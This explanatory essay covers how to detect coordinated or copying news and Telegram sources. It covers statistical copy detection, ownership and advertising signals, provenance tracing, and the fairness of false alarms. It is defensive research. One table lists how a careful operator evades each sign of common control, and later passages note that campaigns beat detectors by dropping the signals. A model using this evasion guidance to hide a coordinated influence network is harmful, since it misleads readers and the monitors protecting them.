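*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes how to detect copying between sources from the data alone. Its key idea is that shared errors indicate dependence, because a question has many wrong answers and two independent sources will seldom pick the same one. Shared correct answers are weaker evidence, since two good sources will often both give the only right answer.

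Suppose two sites each get 2% of their figures wrong, and each figure has 50 possible wrong values, all equally likely. If one site copies the other, it copies 80% of its figures and finds the rest itself. For any one figure, the probabilities are:

| What the two sites publish | If they are independent | If one copies the other | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong value | 0.02² / 50 = 0.000008 | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.016 | Copying, by about 2,000 to 1 |
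| The true value | 0.98² = 0.9604 | 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.9604 ≈ 0.976 | Copying, by about 1.016 to 1 |
| Different values | 0.0396 | 0.2 × 0.0396 = 0.0079 | Independence, by 5 to 1 |

An investigator multiplies these ratios across all the figures both sites publish. Two shared errors are enough to favour copying by 4 million to 1.

In practice, some wrong values are much more common than others. If half of all errors are last year's figure, finding that figure on two sites favours copying by only about 80 to 1. Dong and colleagues extended their model to allow for this.

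They also tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed computer science books and their authors. Taking the most common answer gave the right authors for 71 of 100 books. Allowing for copying between shops and for each shop's accuracy raised this to 87.

### A network that tells the truth

If the sites in a network publish only true figures until they start to deceive, they have no shared errors before then that could reveal copying. Their agreement on true figures is still some evidence of copying. If an investigator assumes that each site gets 2% of its figures wrong, 500 shared figures with no disagreement favour copying by about 3,300 to 1, because two independent sites should have disagreed about 20 times. But if the investigator notices how accurate both sites are and assumes an error rate of 0.1% instead, the same 500 figures favour copying by only 1.5 to 1, because such accurate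 sites would agree on nearly all figures even if they were independent.

Small differences between sites also hide a network. About five typing errors that appear on one site but not the other would cancel out the 3,300-to-1 ratio.

In a simulation, Dong and colleagues added a group of falsifiers to 25 other sources, most of which copied from one another. The lead falsifier told the truth about everything except one value. When the other falsifiers copied all of its values, even 1,000 falsifiers couldn't get the false value accepted. When they copied only 80% and filled in the rest at random, four falsifiers were enough, partly because the method gives a very accurate source a lot of weight. Getting five false values accepted took more than 700 falsifiers.

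While the sites in a coordinated network publish only accurate information, they have almost no errors in common that could reveal their coordination. Once they begin to deceive and all publish the same false figure, that shared error is strong evidence of coordination, but only to someone who already knows the figure is false.

### Signs of common control

Investigators can also look for evidence that the same people run several sites. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the sites have lied yet.

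| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent explanation | How a careful actor avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration records | One person or company registered the sites | A web agency registered them for its clients | Registers them through unconnected people |
| Hosting | The sites run on the same machines | Large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites | Uses separate, popular hosts |
| Advertising and analytics accounts | One account collects the sites' income or visitor data | An agency manages several clients' sites | Uses separate accounts, or none |
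| Reused text | The sites copy each other or a common origin | They subscribe to the same news agency | Rewrites each article |
| Link patterns | The sites promote one another | Specialists in a small field cite each other | Doesn't link the sites together |
| Publication times | The sites respond to the same instruction or feed | They all received the same press release | Spreads publication over time |
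| Common owner | One party can decide what the sites publish | The owner leaves editors alone | Uses front companies |
| Common funder | One party can put pressure on the sites | A foundation supports many independent outlets | Pays through intermediaries |

Several weak signs of coordination can together make a strong case. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) mapped which of 4,076 news websites seemed to copy stories from which others. In one cluster, 338 sites with innocent names such as southindynews.com largely repeated the same text. All 338 had used the same registrar, according to registration records, and the study found that one company, Metric Media, ran them. Sharing a registrar would have proved little by itself, because the registrar has many unrelated customers.

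Advertising accounts can provide clearer evidence that sites are connected. A site that earns money from Google ads carries a code that identifies the account. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022) used these codes to find 112 groups of commonly run sites, totaling more than 1,280 sites. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) found advertising or analytics codes on 385 fake news sites. But a government that pays for its own propaganda doesn't need advertising income, so its sites may carry no such code.

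News outlets with the same owner tend to cover more of the same events. In *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026), Matter and Widmer traced the owners of 4,578 news outlets in North America and Europe. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the events that two outlets covered averaged 0.42 if they had the same immediate owner and 0.04 if they didn't. Some of this overlap is innocent, since outlets with one owner can save money by sharing articles. Tracing owners can be slow, because the chain of ownership involved at least five entities for 45% of the outlets. These long chains were usually due to many small shareholders, not to an owner trying to hide.

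Reused text is the easiest sign of coordination to remove. Metales and colleagues' program matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten. A different test measured how many of an article's names were new. It was very good at telling AI rewrites from independent reports, but it recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source.

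Even when articles are identical and appear at the same time, they may come from legitimate syndication rather than a coordinated operation (*Infini-News*, 2026).

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested several kinds of evidence of coordination by adding invented campaigns to a saved copy of real messages from 195 Telegram channels. Searching for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but did no better than chance when each channel used its own wording. Searching for simultaneous posts worked when a campaign's channels posted within five minutes of each other, but failed when they spread their posts over six hours.

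Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half of the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when the channels posted their message only once a day, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The channels had only two weeks of history, so the test didn't cover a network that had spent years building a record.

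Combining the evidence into one score can introduce errors. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) describes a Telegram channel, rybar, that was the most repetitive source on most events but had the lowest combined score on Telegram. This was partly because rybar writes in Russian, so its wording could hardly overlap with the English channels' wording.

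### When many sources change at once

Real news makes many honest sources change what they publish at the same time. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis studied posted 10,201 messages about Iran and Gaza, ten times the usual number. A monitor that treated every simultaneous change as suspicious would have flagged much of the honest press.

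A monitor should compare a change in posting with what events would predict, but this is hard to do well. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried to reproduce the first day's surge for 100 of the channels. A statistical model that posted more whenever official sources did produced a 1.4-fold rise, and a simulation with AI agents produced a 2.2-fold rise. The real rise was 10.6-fold, so a monitor that relied on either model would have treated most of the surge as unexplained.

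Comparing the suspected group with similar sources outside it may be more reliable. If a strike closes a port, most of the trade press will cover it, so the suspected sources would stand out only if they reported something that comparable sources did not.

A coordinated turn occurs when several sources that have behaved well begin, by arrangement, to deceive people about the same matter at about the same time. A monitor can't see the arrangement, so it would have to look for a combination of other things:

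- The sources change in the same direction on the same claim.
- They change more than events would predict, and more than comparable sources do.
- No common origin, such as an agency report or a revised dataset, explains the change.
- Independent evidence contradicts the claim.

Suppose six sites publish the same false port figure in the same week. If each is wrong 2% of the time and there are 50 possible wrong values, the chance that they all made the same error independently is far below one in a trillion. But if all six take their data from the port authority, which gets one figure in 1,000 wrong, they will innocently share each of its errors. The match therefore shows that the errors have a common cause, but not that the sites are hostile.

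One false figure adds too little to a site's CUSUM score to set off an alarm, but if the sites are monitored together, six would add about 9.7 to the joint score, just over the threshold of 9.21. A single count of the containers would also be enough to check all six sites. However, the six honest sites with bad data from the port authority would set off the same alarm.

Coordinated sites could avoid a noticeable, simultaneous switch from accurate to false claims. One site would publish a false figure, and the others would cite it over the following days, as honest sites do with a new figure.

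### Following a claim back to its origin

Provenance tracing means following a claim back, citation by citation, to the first evidence for it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls that evidence the "evidence root". Five reprints of one press release have the same root and count as one source, but two reporters who gathered information separately at the same event count as two.

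Other fields already check whether seemingly separate sources share an origin. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of a single trial. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a rule from the classical Islamic study of how reports pass from person to person. Under that rule, two chains of transmission support each other only if they share no narrator and at least one is fairly strong by itself.

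Copies count only once, except when the outlet does some work of its own. If four outlets copy 80% of what they publish from another outlet, Dong and colleagues would give each of the four 0.2 of a vote and the original a full vote, for a total of 1.8. An outlet that called the port to confirm the figure would deserve more than 0.2.

When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of lies it accepted fell from about 60% to 9%. It fell to 14% when the copies were rewrites, and to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. But the method doesn't help against sources that agree on a lie without copying each other.

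Forethought has sketched a system that would automate the tracing. It would split documents into single claims, follow the citations for each, estimate any missing links, and store the results publicly. The system would face several difficulties.

Many pages don't name their sources, so software has to infer them from similar wording or matching numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested such methods on papers written by AI research agents. A method that looked for the same number in the supposed source accepted at least 87% of the claims it should have rejected. A stricter method was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but left another 126 uncertified.

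**Circular citation.** Two pages may cite each other, or a long chain of citations may end in a guess. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of pages about invented subjects that all depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented that source's claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in 5% or less. But when every page was equally neutral in tone and only the citations differed, only three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) clearly distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. The others had probably been reacting to how unreliable the weak source sounded, a cue they wouldn't get from a shipping site with a good record.

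Errors accumulate when a model traces a claim through a chain of citations. If it follows each citation correctly 95% of the time, it will reach the right origin of a ten-step chain only about 60% of the time. A correct result can also get lost in a later step. GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of Jiao and colleagues' 100 weak claims when they asked it directly. But when it passed only a written summary to the next step, 76 of the 100 final answers described the claim as established. Attaching its verdict as a label cut this to three.

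If every page cites three others, tracing one claim back five steps means reading 363 pages. That much reading may be worthwhile before signing a large contract, but not to check every sentence in an answer.

Sources can also lie about where they got a claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can't establish a text's origin from the text alone if an attacker could have written the same words. Proof has to come from outside the text, such as a digital code that only the real sender can produce. Like a signed provenance log, such a code can't show whether the claim is true. If the shipping site claims to have counted the containers itself, the buyer can't trace the claim any further and knows only that all five reports come from one source.

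### Who gets flagged, and who decides

A group of exiled journalists who run several small news sites could show most of the signs of common control for good reasons. They might hide their names from registration records because their government threatens their families. They might also share a server and a foundation grant, and translate each other's articles because the group is small. A new site has a different problem, because a monitor has no past behaviour to compare it with.

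False alarms can also fall unevenly across political groups. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis adjusted their meaning-based detector to find 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged about 17% of the real channels. The rate was 27% for channels aligned with Iran, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones. A detector based on shared words, tested during the war, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels but only 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the method and the circumstances can change which groups are flagged.

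A hostile network could exploit the monitor by copying the dockworkers' blog, mistakes included, so that the blog appeared to belong to the network. The basic calculation doesn't show which site copied the other. Dong and colleagues estimate the direction of copying by comparing accuracy. If the figures two sites share are much more accurate than the rest of one site's figures, that site is probably the copier. Dated archives would be better evidence because they show who published first.

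If search companies and AI developers all relied on one monitor, its mistakes could make an honest outlet almost invisible. Governments, media owners and hackers would all have reasons to influence it. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the credibility of anyone who rates them, and perhaps to set up rival tools. It also notes the risk of lawsuits.

Forethought's case for tools that outsiders can inspect applies here too. Openness would let researchers measure errors for each community, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did. It would also let an outlet see the evidence against it and explain, for example, that its articles match another site's because both subscribe to the same news agency. To keep such appeals fair, someone other than the original investigator should decide them, and do so quickly, because an outlet that wins its appeal after an election has already lost most of the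 readers it needed.

One argument against open methods is that they also help attackers. In the Telegram tests, a campaign could defeat several detectors just by removing the sign each one looked for. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) assumes that operators will adapt, and trains its detector against simulated accounts that learn to evade it.

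Keeping the signs of coordination secret offers limited protection, since researchers have been publishing them for years. Secrecy helps least against a patient network, which leaves few signs anyway. A monitor could publish its types of evidence, error rates and the reasons for each decision, while keeping its exact thresholds and upcoming checks secret. Antonakaki and Ioannidis made a similar compromise when they released their detectors and results but withheld the text of the invented campaigns.

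The harm also depends on how an AI system treats a flagged group. Blocking the exiled journalists' sites would silence them. If the system instead counted the sites as one source only for claims they copied from each other, it could still report what they found and give full weight to any facts they gathered separately.
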